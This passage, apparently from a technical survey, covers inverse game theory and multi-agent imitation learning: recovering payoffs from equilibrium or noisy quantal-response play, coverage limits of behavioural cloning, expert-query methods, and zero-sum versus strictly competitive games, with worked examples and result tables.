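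max over x in O₁(A), min over y in O₂(A) of xᵀBy,

where O₁(A) and O₂(A) are the two players' sets of optimal strategies in the original game. In other words, the players play the game B but may use only strategies that are optimal in A. To a first approximation, they can't afford to give up anything in the original game for the sake of a tiny change, but they can choose freely among strategies that were already optimal.

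In the safe-option game, suppose the safe payoff rises from 0 to δ. Row's optimal strategies before the change were (t, t, 1 − 2t), and row receives the extra δ whenever row plays safe, so xᵀBy = 1 − 2t. Row does best with t = 0, so the game's value has slope 1 in δ. If the safe payoff falls instead, row avoids the loss by choosing t = 1/2, and the slope is 0. The value is therefore max(0, δ), which has a kink at δ = 0.

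An algorithm that computes the slope from a single equilibrium would get 1 − 2t, which could be any number from 0 to 1. With t = 1/4 it would get 1/2, which is the wrong slope in both directions. If each player has only one optimal strategy, the equilibrium is unique and there is no kink.

*Marginal Values of a Stochastic Game* (Attia, Oliu-Barton and Saona, 2024) extends the formula to discounted stochastic games in which the payoffs, transition probabilities and discount rate may all change. If only the payoffs change, the same rule applies, with the players restricted to their optimal stationary strategies. Wang and Klabjan's method adds the two differences, which cancels the value, so this kink doesn't affect their objective directly.

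### States that equilibrium play never visits

The demonstrations in the chasing game covered 320,000 moments of play, fewer than the number of states. Even if each moment had been drawn uniformly at random from all the states, about 44% of the states would have been missing. Wang and Klabjan assume that the experts play the current equilibrium strategies in the missing states. Those states then add nothing to the gap, and the reward network has to generalise from the others.

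With a single agent, good coverage can make up for poor demonstrations. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) gives two guarantees for recovering the rewards that would explain an optimal agent's behaviour. One requires a near-optimal demonstrator, while the other requires only that the demonstrations cover enough of the possible behaviour. Coverage is harder in a game because an opponent can steer play into states the experts avoided.

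Suppose column can either end the game with a payoff of 0 or make row choose between two doors. One door gives row a payoff of 1 and the other gives row a payoff of −3. An expert row player knows which door is better, so an expert column player always ends the game, and the demonstrations never include row's choice of door. A learner who copies the row expert therefore has to guess. Choosing each door half the time loses 1 on average, and favoring one door loses more if that door is the worse one. A column player facing this learner would therefore stop ending the game.

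Inferring the reward doesn't help. Column's behaviour shows that row could get at least 0 by choosing a door, but not which door to choose. More generally, if the players never visit a state, the observer has only limits on its value and no equations for it. A copy of the safe-option game would add six unknown dimensions, one for each payoff, if the players never visited it, and three, four or five if they did.

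Most of the theory on this problem concerns imitation, which Liao and colleagues distinguish from recovering rewards. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) studies how to learn an approximate equilibrium of a zero-sum stochastic game from matches between two equilibrium players. It measures failure by the Nash gap, the total that best-responding opponents could gain against the learner's two strategies.

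The simplest method is behavioural cloning, which copies how often the expert took each action in each state and chooses uniformly at random in states missing from the record. Its guarantee depends on a coverage coefficient, C. To define C, one player uses a best response to the copy of the other player, but plays it against the real expert. Each state's ratio is how often this match visits it divided by how often the recorded matches do. The ratio is infinite if this match can reach a state that the experts never visited. C is the sum of the two players' largest ratios.

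With N recorded matches, S states and at most A actions per player, the Nash gap is at most

C · 8/(1 − γ)² · √(S A log²(2S/p)/N)

with probability at least 1 − p. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many matches, and doubling C has to be offset by four times as many as well.

If C is infinite, more data may not help. For any method that learns only from a fixed record, *Learning Equilibria from Data* constructs a zero-sum game in which the expected Nash gap is at least 1/(1 − γ), even with unlimited data and known transition probabilities. An equilibrium protects each player against an opponent who deviates alone. The experts therefore have no reason to visit states reached only if both players deviate, but a learner who makes mistakes may end up there.

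The paper also suggested that, with unlimited data, it would be enough to check which states an opponent could reach by best responding to the experts themselves. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by most of the same researchers, showed that this is not enough. It uses a game with three states that resembles the choice of doors. In the first state, column can move to a harmless state or to one with a version of matching pennies that favours row. Column would lose by choosing matching pennies against the real expert, so no best response to the expert goes there and the coefficient is finite. But column may win there against a copy that has never seen that state. In an H-round version of this game, no method that learns from a fixed record can guarantee an expected Nash gap below (H − 1)/60.

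The relevant coefficient is therefore C_max, the largest ratio over best responses to any strategy the learner might produce. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* proves that a learner may need on the order of C_max/ε² matches to reduce the gap to ε. Distinguishing two versions of matching pennies whose values differ by ε takes about 1/ε² observations, and the state containing that game may appear in only one of every C_max matches. Ignoring other factors, behavioural cloning needs on the order of C_max²/ε² matches, so no method that learns from a fixed record can improve on its 1/ε² scaling.

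Copying is safer in two situations. Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, prove that, for any number of players, a copy is an equilibrium if the experts visit every state and the copy exactly matches how often they take each action in each state. They also show that small copying errors lead to a small Nash gap if each expert's strategy is best whatever the others do. The best response to any copy is then the expert's own strategy, so an opponent has no reason to steer play far from the recorded states.

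Multiple equilibria can also help here, since different equilibria may visit different states. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* tests this in a race on a 3-by-3 grid, where the first player to reach the goal wins 1 from the other. Behavioural cloning was less exploitable when the demonstrations came from a mixture of several equilibria than when they came from one, but its exploitability still didn't fall to zero as the data grew. A mixture may not be enough in the choice of doors either, because if column strictly prefers to end the game, no equilibrium ever reaches the doors. If the better door had a payoff of exactly 0, column would be indifferent, and in some equilibria the observer would see row choose a door.

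### Asking the expert

A learner that can ask the experts what they would do in any state reached during training doesn't need demonstrations that cover every state, but finding the states worth asking about is difficult. *Learning Equilibria from Data* proposes two methods. In one, MAIL-BRO, an oracle supplies a best response to the learner's current imitation of the experts, and the learner asks the experts about states that this opponent reaches. But computing a best response normally requires the rewards, which the learner doesn't know.

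MURMAIL avoids the oracle by training an opponent to reach the states where the copy differs most from the expert. The learner queries the expert at those states, updates the copy and repeats the process. This works because a best response can exploit the copy only where the copy differs from the expert. However, MURMAIL has to solve a new reinforcement learning problem for each player in every round.

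*Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* replaces these repeated searches with a single exploration phase. Its method, MAIL-WARM, holds one expert's strategy fixed and trains the other player to reach each state at each point in the game. It records the expert's actions, repeats the process with the roles reversed, and applies behavioural cloning to the new records. The exploration uses artificial rewards for reaching states, so the learner doesn't need to know the true rewards.

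| Method | Needs | Expert data for a Nash gap of ε | Increase in data to halve the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Finite C_max | order of 1/ε² | 4 times |
| MAIL-BRO | Expert queries and a best-response oracle | order of 1/ε⁴ | 16 times |
| MURMAIL | Expert queries | order of 1/ε⁸ | 256 times |
| MAIL-WARM | Expert queries | order of 1/ε² | 4 times |

Even with queries, no method can improve on the 1/ε² rate, because the learner must still distinguish slightly different versions of matching pennies. In the grid race, MURMAIL and MAIL-WARM both reduced the gap as they made more queries, and MAIL-WARM needed far fewer. The bound for MAIL-WARM still grows with the cube of the number of states and the seventh power of the length of the game.

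An observer who wants to infer the rewards could use the same answers to write down the linear equilibrium conditions for states missing from the original record. But this requires the experts to cooperate. A company studying a competitor's pricing algorithm usually can't query it for the price it would set in a market that has never existed.

### Generalising to unseen states

Even without queries, a learner may be able to use what the experts did in similar states. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (Viano, Freihaut et al., 2026) describes states and actions by numerical features, such as the players' relative positions, and measures how well the demonstrations cover these features rather than individual states. It assumes that expected rewards and transitions are linear in the features when the opponent plays as the expert does. The learner can then handle an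 unrecorded state if the recorded ones cover its features.

The right features are hard to find. If every state had identical features, coverage would be perfect, but the learner couldn't tell the states apart. In the grid race, Viano and colleagues tried a separate feature for each state and action, a set of 80 features based on relative positions, and features from a neural network. Behavioural cloning matched the recorded actions perfectly with the first two sets, but its Nash gap fell to zero only with the network's features. With expert queries, the gap also fell to zero for the first two sets, and faster with the smaller one.

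Viano and colleagues then combined exploration and expert queries with deep neural networks. In tic-tac-toe, this method brought the Nash gap close to zero, while ordinary cloning did not. Connect Four is too large to calculate the gap, so they measured how often the copied first player won against opponents of different strengths.

| Opponent | Cloning with exploration and queries | Cloning alone |
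|---|---|---|
| Trained to exploit the copy | 21% | 0% |
| Perfect solver, noise level 1 | 32% | 0% |
| Noise level 2 | 60% | 5% |
| Noise level 3 | 81% | 21% |
| Noise level 4 | 92% | 40% |
| Noise level 5 | 97% | 54% |

Exploration helps against every opponent, but the better copy still wins only about one game in five against an opponent trained to exploit it. A perfect copy would win every game, because the first player in Connect Four can always force a win.

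## Inference from noisy play with a single equilibrium

Wang and Klabjan compared imperfect experts with equilibrium players who make no mistakes. An observer can instead treat mistakes as part of the equilibrium, by assuming that both players err at random and that each allows for the other's errors. A two-player zero-sum game then has exactly one equilibrium, so the observer does not have to guess which one the players selected, but does have to rely on a model of their errors.

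### Quantal response equilibrium

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, introduced an equilibrium in which players choose better actions more often, but not always. In its most common version, the logit form, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(u/τ), where u is the action's expected payoff and τ is a positive noise level. In a zero-sum game with row's payoff matrix A, the strategies x and y form a quantal response equilibrium if

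xᵢ = exp((Ay)ᵢ/τ) / Σₖ exp((Ay)ₖ/τ) and yⱼ = exp(−(Aᵀx)ⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(−(Aᵀx)ₖ/τ).

An action whose expected reward is τ higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. If τ is very large, the players choose almost uniformly at random. As τ falls towards 0, the equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium.

The same strategies solve a game in which both players also value randomness. Let H(x) = −Σ xᵢ ln xᵢ be the entropy of x, which is highest when x is uniform. In the entropy-regularised game, row maximises and column minimises

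f(x, y) = xᵀAy + τH(x) − τH(y).

When row plays its best reply to y, it gains nothing by shifting a little probability from one action to another. This means (Ay)ᵢ − τ ln xᵢ is the same for every action i, so xᵢ is proportional to exp((Ay)ᵢ/τ). Column's best reply has the matching form.

The entropy terms make f strictly concave in x and strictly convex in y, so each player has only one best reply to any strategy of the opponent. Because f is still a zero-sum payoff, its equilibria are interchangeable. If (x, y) and (x′, y′) are both equilibria, then so is (x′, y), which makes x and x′ both best replies to y. Therefore x = x′, and y = y′ by the same argument. This proof works at every positive noise level, even if the two players have different noise levels.

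In the safe-option game's only quantal response equilibrium, column plays each of its two actions with probability 1/2 and row plays each of its three with probability 1/3. Row's actions then all have an expected payoff of 0, so row has no reason to favour any of them. Row's strategy is the optimal one with t = 1/3, and it is the same at every noise level, however small.

Noise does not guarantee a single equilibrium in general-sum games, because the players are no longer maximising and minimising the same function. In the driving game, a driver gains 11 by choosing the same side as the other. If τ is at least 5.5, the only equilibrium is for both drivers to choose each side half the time. At τ = 5 there are three equilibria: both keep left 75% of the time, both keep right 75% of the time, or both choose each side half the time.

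Freihaut and Ramponi propose entropy regularisation as a way to ensure a unique equilibrium in general-sum games, but multiple equilibria can remain when noise is low. In their Stag Hunt, each hunter gets 3 if both hunt stag, 1 if both hunt hare and 0 otherwise. With τ = 0.25, the game has one equilibrium in which both almost always hunt stag and another in which each hunts hare 97% of the time.

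McKelvey and Palfrey show that letting the noise vanish picks out one Nash equilibrium in almost every game, including general-sum ones. But an observer who uses this selection rule has to assume that the players follow it.

### Learning payoffs through a game solver

Ling, Fang and Kolter (2018), in *What Game Are We Playing?*, used this equilibrium to learn the payoffs of zero-sum games from observed actions. They did not use Nash equilibrium because it gives many actions probability zero, there may be several equilibria, and a small change in the payoffs can change the strategies abruptly. In the safe-option game, for example, raising the safe payoff from just below 0 to just above it makes row switch from never playing safe to always playing safe.

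The method starts with a guess at the payoffs, which may depend on observable conditions such as the weather. A solver computes the quantal response equilibrium for that guess, and the observer calculates how probable the recorded actions are under it. The solver then calculates how a small change in each payoff would change that probability, and the method adjusts the payoffs to raise it. The equilibrium is the solution to a set of smooth equations, so the solver can differentiate them to find how the strategies respond to the payoffs. This requires solving one linear system.

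A single equilibrium also solves the likelihood problem that Lin and colleagues faced. Each candidate payoff matrix implies one probability for every action, so the observer doesn't need a rule for how players choose among equilibria.

Ling and colleagues tested the method on three simulated games:

- **Rock-paper-scissors with unequal stakes.** The stakes for the three winning combinations each depended on two observed features. Accuracy generally improved with more data, although going from 2,000 to 5,000 observations improved only the predicted strategies and not the estimated parameters. With about 200 observations, the learned payoffs sometimes diverged from the true ones.
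- **One-card poker with four cards.** The deck was stacked, and the observer had to infer the probability of each card from the betting. Simply counting the cards would also work, but the authors point out that their method can learn what the players believe about the deck, even if they are wrong.
- **A security game.** A defender divided five analysts between two targets, and an attacker chose which target to attack. Each analyst guarding the target independently had a 50% chance of stopping the attack. The observer saw only the defender's choices but could still recover the value of both targets.

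The targets' values can be recovered from just one player's behaviour. The defender has six ways to divide the analysts, so the defender's strategy supplies five independent frequencies for estimating only two unknown values. The attacker's strategy can be computed from the model.

Poker takes several moves, and a complete plan must specify what to do with every card. With four cards, each player has 256 such plans. Ling and colleagues avoid listing them by adding an entropy term at each decision, weighted by the probability that the player's own earlier choices lead there. They prove that this produces the same play as the quantal response equilibrium over complete plans. Each player's strategy then needs only 16 numbers.

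They also acknowledge that infinitely many payoff matrices can produce the same equilibrium unless the payoffs depend on few enough parameters. Their experiments all use few parameters and fix the noise level at 1.

### Turning the equilibrium into linear equations

Liao and colleagues worked out when the observer can recover the payoffs. Their starting point is that logarithms make the equilibrium conditions linear. Dividing the probability of one action by that of another cancels the sums in the denominators, which leaves

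(Ay)ᵢ − (Ay)₁ = τ ln(xᵢ/x₁) for each of row's other actions i, and

(Aᵀx)ⱼ − (Aᵀx)₁ = −τ ln(yⱼ/y₁) for each of column's other actions j.

If the row player has m actions and the column player has n, there are m + n − 2 equations. The observer can estimate x and y from how often the players take each action. If the observer also knows τ, only A is unknown.

With noise, unequal frequencies show how much better one action is than another. Without noise, players who use all their actions must be indifferent among them, so the right-hand sides of the equations are all zero. The number of equations is the same in both cases, so noise leaves just as many dimensions undetermined, which is 82 for a game with ten actions per player.

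Liao and colleagues therefore assume that the payoffs depend on d unknown parameters θ through known features φ:

A(i, j) = θ₁φ₁(i, j) + … + θ_dφ_d(i, j).

In a pricing game, for instance, one feature might be the difference between the two firms' prices. Substituting this formula into the equations gives a linear system

Xθ = τz,

where X is a matrix with m + n − 2 rows and d columns, and z lists the logarithms, with a minus sign on column's. The parameters are identified exactly if and only if X has rank d. This requires d to be at most m + n − 2, but a small enough d is not sufficient, because X also depends on how the players behave.

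In the simplest case where this works, row has two actions. One always pays θ and the other always pays 0, whatever column does. If row chooses the first action 75% of the time, the equation is

θ = τ ln(0.75/0.25) = τ ln 3 ≈ 1.10τ.

If τ = 1, then θ is about 1.10. An observer who assumed a Nash equilibrium would instead conclude that θ = 0, since a player who chose without noise would mix only if the two actions had the same payoff.

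In matching pennies, let θ be the stake, so that row wins θ if the coins match and loses θ if they differ. Both players choose heads half the time whatever the stake is. Against an opponent who plays this way, each player's two actions have the same average payoff for every θ. Every entry of X is therefore zero, so its rank is 0 instead of 1. The observer can't determine the size or sign of the stake, just as in the case without noise.

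A change to the rules can make the stake identifiable. If column must pay row an extra 1 whenever both show heads, the equation for row becomes

(4h − 2)θ + h = τ ln(g/(1 − g)),

where g and h are the probabilities that row and column show heads. With θ = 1 and τ = 1, row shows heads about 49% of the time and column about 39%. Putting these numbers into the equation gives a stake close to 1 with the correct sign. The extra payment makes the players treat heads and tails differently, and how they do so depends on the stake.

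A constant added to every payoff still cancels from every equation. A feature that has the same value for every pair of actions would fill a column of X with zeros, so the rank condition would fail. Liao and colleagues therefore rely on the assumed formula to rule out such a constant when they identify the payoffs exactly.

Freihaut and Ramponi consider another restriction, in which the payoff is the sum of a term that depends only on row's action and a term that depends only on column's. In a one-move game, the equations then determine the payoff up to a constant. But each player's best action no longer depends on what the opponent does, so this restriction removes most of the strategic interaction.

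### Estimation from finite data

To estimate θ, Liao and colleagues replace the true strategies with the observed frequencies and solve the equations by least squares. With N observations, the sum of the squared errors in the payoffs is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most of order

(m² + n² + (m + n) ln(1/δ))/N.

The typical error therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

Rare actions are a problem because the equations contain logarithms of their frequencies. If an action never appears in the data, its estimated frequency is 0 and the logarithm is infinite. This happens easily at low noise, where an action with a payoff 10τ below the best one's appears only about once for every 22,000 times the player chooses the best one. The guarantee applies only once the observer has enough data to estimate even the smallest probabilities reasonably well.

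If the rank condition fails, the method returns a confidence set instead of a single answer. The set contains every θ within a fixed length limit that nearly satisfies the estimated equations. With a suitable tolerance, it contains all the feasible parameters with high probability, and it shrinks towards the true feasible set at the same 1/√N rate. In matching pennies, the feasible set consists of every stake within the limit, both positive and negative. Liao and colleagues also suggest choosing the shortest feasible θ in the 2025 conference version. With exact knowledge of play in matching pennies, this would give the degenerate solution of a zero stake.

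Every θ in the true feasible set implies the same play, because the observed strategies are a quantal response equilibrium under each θ's payoffs, and each payoff matrix has only one such equilibrium. An inferred reward from this set therefore can't create new equilibria, as it could if the players chose without noise. This holds only while the rules and the noise level stay the same.

The simulations show this difference between recovering payoffs and predicting play. In one game, the players had four and six actions, and two parameters were unknown. As the number of observations rose from 1,000 to 1,000,000, the errors in the parameters, the payoffs and the predicted strategies all fell at close to the expected rate. In the other game, each player had six actions, and six parameters were unknown. Ten equations could in principle determine them, but the rank condition failed, so the estimated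 payoffs did not necessarily approach the true ones. The predicted strategies still approached the true strategies.

### Stochastic games with noisy players

Liao and colleagues extend the method to stochastic games with a fixed number of moves. The equations now use total payoffs, which include the payoffs players expect to receive later, and the same parameters apply in every state. Each state adds its own m + n − 2 equations, so several states together may identify parameters that no single state could.

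The observer first infers the total payoffs for each move, then subtracts the discounted value of the next state. This is the same method as for players without noise, except that the value now includes the entropy terms. To do the subtraction, the observer also has to estimate the transition probabilities. The reward at a given move can be identified only if the rank condition holds at that move and every later move, because ambiguity about later payoffs carries back to earlier rewards.

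The rank condition again excludes some ambiguities by assumption. The parameters can be unique only if the features do not allow potential-based shaping.

With T recorded matches, the error in the set of feasible rewards is of order 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors. This guarantee requires every state to occur with at least some minimum probability at every move. In a second version, the observer also assumes that the players' strategies follow a formula with few parameters, so frequently visited states provide information about rare ones. This version doesn't require good coverage of every state, but it bounds only the average error across the states the players visit.

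The numerical test used four states, five actions per player, six moves and two parameters. The table gives average errors over 100 repetitions.

| Sample size | Error in the rewards | Error in the predicted strategies |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.46 | 0.0071 |
| 20,000 | 1.90 | 0.0051 |
| 50,000 | 1.56 | 0.0033 |
| 100,000 | 1.44 | 0.0024 |

Ten times as much data should reduce an error by a factor of about 3.2. The error in the predicted strategies falls by a factor of 2.9, but the error in the rewards falls by a factor of only 1.7, and most of that improvement comes early. Liao and colleagues say the results confirm that their method is consistent, meaning that its estimates approach the truth as data grows. The results for the strategies support that claim much better than the results for the rewards do.

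### When the noise level is unknown

Ling and colleagues and Liao and colleagues both assume that the observer knows the noise level. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) drops this assumption. The equilibrium depends only on the ratio of payoffs to noise, so a careless player with a lot at stake can behave exactly like a careful player with little at stake. In the example with a payoff of θ, an observer who sees the first action 75% of the time learns only that θ/τ = ln 3.

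This ambiguity matters when the observer wants to predict the effect of a payment in known units. Suppose the row player in that example starts receiving an extra 1 for choosing the other action. If τ = 1, then θ is 1.10 and the player will still choose the first action 52% of the time. If τ = 0.1, then θ is only 0.11 and the player will almost never choose it.

Virk and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by assuming that the observer knows C, the length of θ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Least squares gives an estimate of θ/τ, which has length C/τ. Dividing C by the length of this estimate gives an estimate of τ, and multiplying the two estimates gives an estimate of θ.

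They prove that θ and τ are uniquely identified if and only if X has rank d and the players do not choose uniformly at random. The second condition is redundant when C is positive. If X has rank d and θ is not zero, then Xθ cannot be zero, so at least one player must favour some actions over others. Matching pennies fails both conditions.

The known length provides a lot of information when there are few parameters. If there is only one, its length is its size, and only its sign and the noise level are left to estimate from the data. With several parameters, the data also determine their relative sizes, which remain correct even if the observer has the wrong length. The estimated noise level is then wrong by the same factor as the length.

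The observer could also find the scale by watching how players respond to a known payment. Paying row an extra 1 for the other action lowers the log odds of the first action by 1/τ. If the first action's frequency falls from 75% to 52%, τ must be close to 1. This calculation assumes that the payment doesn't change the noise level.

If every action has at least some minimum probability, the errors in both θ and τ are of order

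√((m + n) ln(1/δ)/N)

with probability at least 1 − δ. Virk and colleagues tested this on random games with ten actions per player, five parameters and a true noise level of 2. Theory predicts that the errors fall as N to the power −0.5, and the measured powers were −0.49 for θ and −0.48 for τ.

They also compared their method with one that takes the noise level as given, using 10,000 observations. The true θ had length 1.

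| Noise level | Average error in θ |
|---|---|
| Estimated using the known length | 0.12 |
| Assumed to be 2 (correct) | 0.14 |
| Assumed to be 1 | 0.50 |
| Assumed to be 4 | 1.04 |

The large errors follow almost directly from the scale ambiguity. Halving the assumed noise halves the estimate of θ, which creates an error of about half the length of θ, and doubling the assumed noise creates an error of about the full length. The blind method probably does slightly better than the one with the correct noise level because it is given the exact length of θ.

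In another experiment, the relative sizes of the parameters stayed accurate as the assumed length ranged from a tenth of the true value to ten times it. Virk and colleagues also tested stochastic games with eight states, five actions per player and a discount factor of 0.9. The errors in the inferred rewards fell as the number of observations raised to the power −0.50 when the observer knew the transition probabilities, and −0.48 when the observer had to estimate them.

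### Relying on the noise model

The observer no longer has to guess which equilibrium the players selected, but only because the assumed noise model allows just one for any given payoffs. In the safe-option game, players who make no mistakes could be at a Nash equilibrium where column plays heads and tails equally often, while row plays heads and tails a quarter of the time each and safe half the time. All three of row's actions then have an average payoff of 0. But an observer who assumes logit noise expects equally good actions to be equally common. Since row plays safe twice as often as heads, the observer will conclude that safe's average payoff is τ ln 2 higher, or 0.69 if τ = 1. If row always plays safe, no finite payoffs can explain the observed play under logit noise.

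The simulations do not test this assumption, because Liao et al. and Virk et al. generated their data from the same quantal response equilibrium that their methods assume. Their results show how well an observer can recover payoffs if the noise model is correct, but not how well that model describes real players.

The logit form corresponds to players who misjudge the payoff of each action by an independent random amount drawn from a particular distribution. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) shows that if the observer doesn't assume a distribution, a quantal response equilibrium can explain any behaviour in any one-move game, as long as every action has positive probability. This is true even if the errors average zero and are independent across actions.

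A simple version of their construction reverses the conclusion of the 75% example. Suppose the first action pays 1 less than the other, so θ = −1. Row overestimates the first action's payoff by 1.5 in three rounds out of four and underestimates it by 4.5 in the remaining round. These errors average zero, but row chooses the worse action 75% of the time.

This example is impossible if the errors for all actions are independent and have the same distribution, because better actions are then played more often. The observer can infer that θ is positive, but the estimate of its size still depends on the error distribution. Replacing the logit errors with normal errors of the same spread would raise the estimate by about 11%.

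Experiments with people have also found problems with the standard assumptions. Haile and colleagues cite a study by McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber in which the logit model did not fit asymmetric two-action games when it assumed the same noise level for both players. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey rejected independent, identically distributed errors in an asymmetric version of matching pennies, but fit the data by adding risk aversion.

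Differences in noise also make it risky to combine records from several matches, a problem that does not arise when players make no mistakes. Suppose row's first action has payoff θ = 1, and half of the row players have a noise level of 0.5 while the other half have a noise level of 2. The less noisy half choose the first action 88% of the time and the noisier half 62%, which is about 75% overall. An observer who uses the average noise level of 1.25 will estimate θ as 1.38.

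In *Large Scale Learning of Agent Rationality in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2019), Ling, Fang and Kolter relaxed their earlier assumption that everyone has the same noise level. Their newer model can learn a separate noise level for each player and each stage of the game. The equilibrium remains unique because the entropy terms still make the problem strictly concave for one player and strictly convex for the other. They also show that rescaling the payoffs cannot replace separate noise levels. For example, in a symmetric game of rock-paper-scissors with unequal stakes, a strong and a weak player behave differently, but a common noise level would make them behave the same.

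The newer model also addresses the problem that the logit model's predictions depend on how the observer lists the actions. If a traveller is equally happy with a car, a red bus and a blue bus, the logit model predicts that each has a probability of one third, although the colour of the bus should not affect how often the traveller takes the car. Similarly, if row can sit out the safe-option game by saying either "pass" or "skip", the logit model predicts that row will sit out half the time instead of a third, even though the extra option doesn't change the payoffs. Ling, Fang and Kolter solve this by grouping similar actions, but the observer has to know the groups in advance.

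## How the guarantees fail when payoffs are not strictly opposed

The methods described so far assume a zero-sum game. Without that assumption, the unique value, interchangeability and safe pooling can fail, together or separately. Some of these failures show up in the data, but in other cases the players behave exactly as they would in a zero-sum game.

### Battle of the sexes

In the battle of the sexes game, a couple want to spend the evening together, but the row player prefers a concert and the column player prefers a film.

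| Payoffs (row, column) | Column goes to the concert | Column goes to the film |
|---|---|---|
| Row goes to the concert | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Row goes to the film | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

It is an equilibrium for both to go to the concert or for both to go to the film. In a third equilibrium, row goes to the concert with probability 2/3 and column with probability 1/3, and each gets an average payoff of 2/3. The three equilibria are worth 2, 1 and 2/3 to row, so the observer can't forecast row's payoff without knowing which one the couple will play. Strategies from different equilibria can't be combined either, because if row plays the concert equilibrium and column plays the film equilibrium, they spend the evening apart.

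Equilibrium strategies and minimax strategies also no longer coincide. Row can guarantee an expected payoff of 2/3 only by going to the concert with probability 1/3, which row does in none of the three equilibria. If both players used their minimax strategies, column would go to the concert two thirds of the time, and row would do better by always going there.

Suppose an observer records 100 such couples, 50 at the concert and 50 at the film, but notes only how often each player takes each action. The observer knows that an evening apart is worth 0 to both players, and wants to infer a, the value to row of a concert together, and b, the value of a film together. In the pooled record, column goes to the concert half the time. Row also goes to both places, so if the record came from a single equilibrium, row would have to be indifferent between them:

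½a = ½b, so a = b.

The same calculation for column gives the same answer. The observer concludes that each player likes the two outcomes equally, although each likes one twice as much as the other.

If a fraction w of the couples go to the concert, the condition becomes wa = (1 − w)b, so a/b = (1 − w)/w. With 80 couples at the concert, the observer would infer that both players value the film four times as much as the concert. The observer's estimate of the concert's value relative to the film therefore falls as more couples go to the concert. Whatever the split, the observer also infers the same ratio for the row and column players, so the estimate is wrong for at least one of them.

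The observer would have caught the mistake by checking the joint frequencies. Two players who independently went to each place half the time would be apart on half of their evenings, and the chance of ten couples in a row ending up together would be 1 in 1,024. The observer would realise that the couples were playing different equilibria or following a shared signal. In either case, row's payoffs only have to satisfy a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0, so the observer would no longer wrongly conclude that a = b, but still could not determine the true ratio.

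Couples playing the mixed equilibrium would reveal the ratio of a to b. Column would go to the concert a third of the time, so row would be indifferent only if a/3 = 2b/3, or a = 2b. The observer therefore learns the most about these couples' tastes from the equilibrium with the lowest payoffs for both partners, in which they are apart on five evenings out of nine.

### Strictly competitive games

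The guarantees don't require payoffs to sum to exactly zero. A game is strictly competitive if any change in the players' mixed strategies either raises one player's expected payoff and lowers the other's, or leaves both unchanged. *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games* (Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, 2009) proves that every such two-player game is a rescaled zero-sum game. If the row player's payoffs are A, the column player's are −λA + μ for some positive λ and constant μ. Aumann had stated this without proof in 1987.

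One of their two proofs rescales row's payoff and column's loss to run from 0 to 1, then compares them. Because the players' interests are opposed, row's best outcome is column's worst, so both numbers are 1 there. Suppose the two scales differ elsewhere, and that the largest difference is at an outcome where row's payoff is 0.6 and column's loss is 0.7. The players can mix between row's best and worst outcomes to give row an expected payoff of exactly 0.6. Strict competition then requires column's expected loss to be 0.7. But the difference under this mixture is an average that includes the best outcome, where the difference is 0, so it must be smaller than 0.1. This contradiction means the two scales are the same everywhere.

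Rescaling changes neither player's best responses, so the equilibria remain interchangeable and each player gets the same payoff in all of them. With noisy players, a larger λ has the same effect as less noise for the column player, so the equilibrium is still unique.

The online essay *zero sum is a misnomer* plots each outcome as a point, with the row player's payoff on one axis and the column player's on the other. In a rescaled zero-sum game, these points all lie on a downward-sloping straight line. Players ranking the outcomes in opposite orders is not enough to guarantee this. Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser (2024), in *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum*, extend the theorem to a wider class of games and warn that interests opposed over pure outcomes may not stay opposed once players can mix.

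Suppose that in the safe-option game, column dislikes risk and values a round at 0.5 when row plays safe, while the other payoffs stay the same. Row still ranks the outcomes as win, safe, loss, and column ranks them in the reverse order. Row's payoffs are unchanged, and column's extra 0.5 doesn't depend on whether column shows heads or tails, so the equilibria are the same as before. Row's payoff is 0 in every equilibrium, but column's is now 0.5 times the probability that row plays safe, so it ranges from 0 to 0.5.

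The definition that compares only pure strategies matters to an observer, who is likely to judge whether interests are opposed from wins, losses and draws, although Adler and colleagues describe it as a generalisation "of no interest".

### Games with the same best responses as a zero-sum game

The modified safe-option game is an example of a broader pattern. Adding an amount to a player's payoff that depends only on the opponent's action never affects that player's choices, because the player gets the same amount whatever they do. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) calls games that differ only by such amounts strategically equivalent, and notes that they have the same best responses and Nash equilibria.

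In *Strategically zero-sum games* (1978), Moulin and Vial introduced the class of games that are equivalent to a zero-sum game in this sense, allowing also for a change of scale. They showed that these are exactly the games in which players in an equilibrium where they use all their actions can't do better by correlating their choices through a signal. The battle of the sexes is not in this class. If the couple let a coin toss decide where they both go, each gets 1.5 on average, compared with 2/3 in the mixed equilibrium.

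A strategically zero-sum game has the same equilibria as its zero-sum counterpart, so its equilibria are interchangeable and each player's equilibrium strategies form a convex set. Pooling therefore remains safe, but the unique value can disappear. Viossat points out in *The Geometry of Nash Equilibria and Correlated Equilibria* that these games may have infinitely many equilibrium payoffs, as the column player does in the modified safe-option game.

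Equilibrium strategies may also stop being minimax strategies. Suppose row in matching pennies receives a bonus of 2 whenever column shows heads. Both players still toss fair coins in equilibrium, which gives row an average of 1. But row could guarantee 1 by always showing tails, whereas a fair coin guarantees only 0. An observer who applied the single-player minimax test to row's strategy would therefore wrongly reject row's true payoffs.

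Viossat proves that equilibria are also interchangeable in some games outside this class, including versions of rock-paper-scissors in which the loser loses more than the winner gains. But almost every game in Viossat's larger class has only one equilibrium. As in the zero-sum case, a game in this larger class can have several equilibria only if there is an exact tie.

### The donation game

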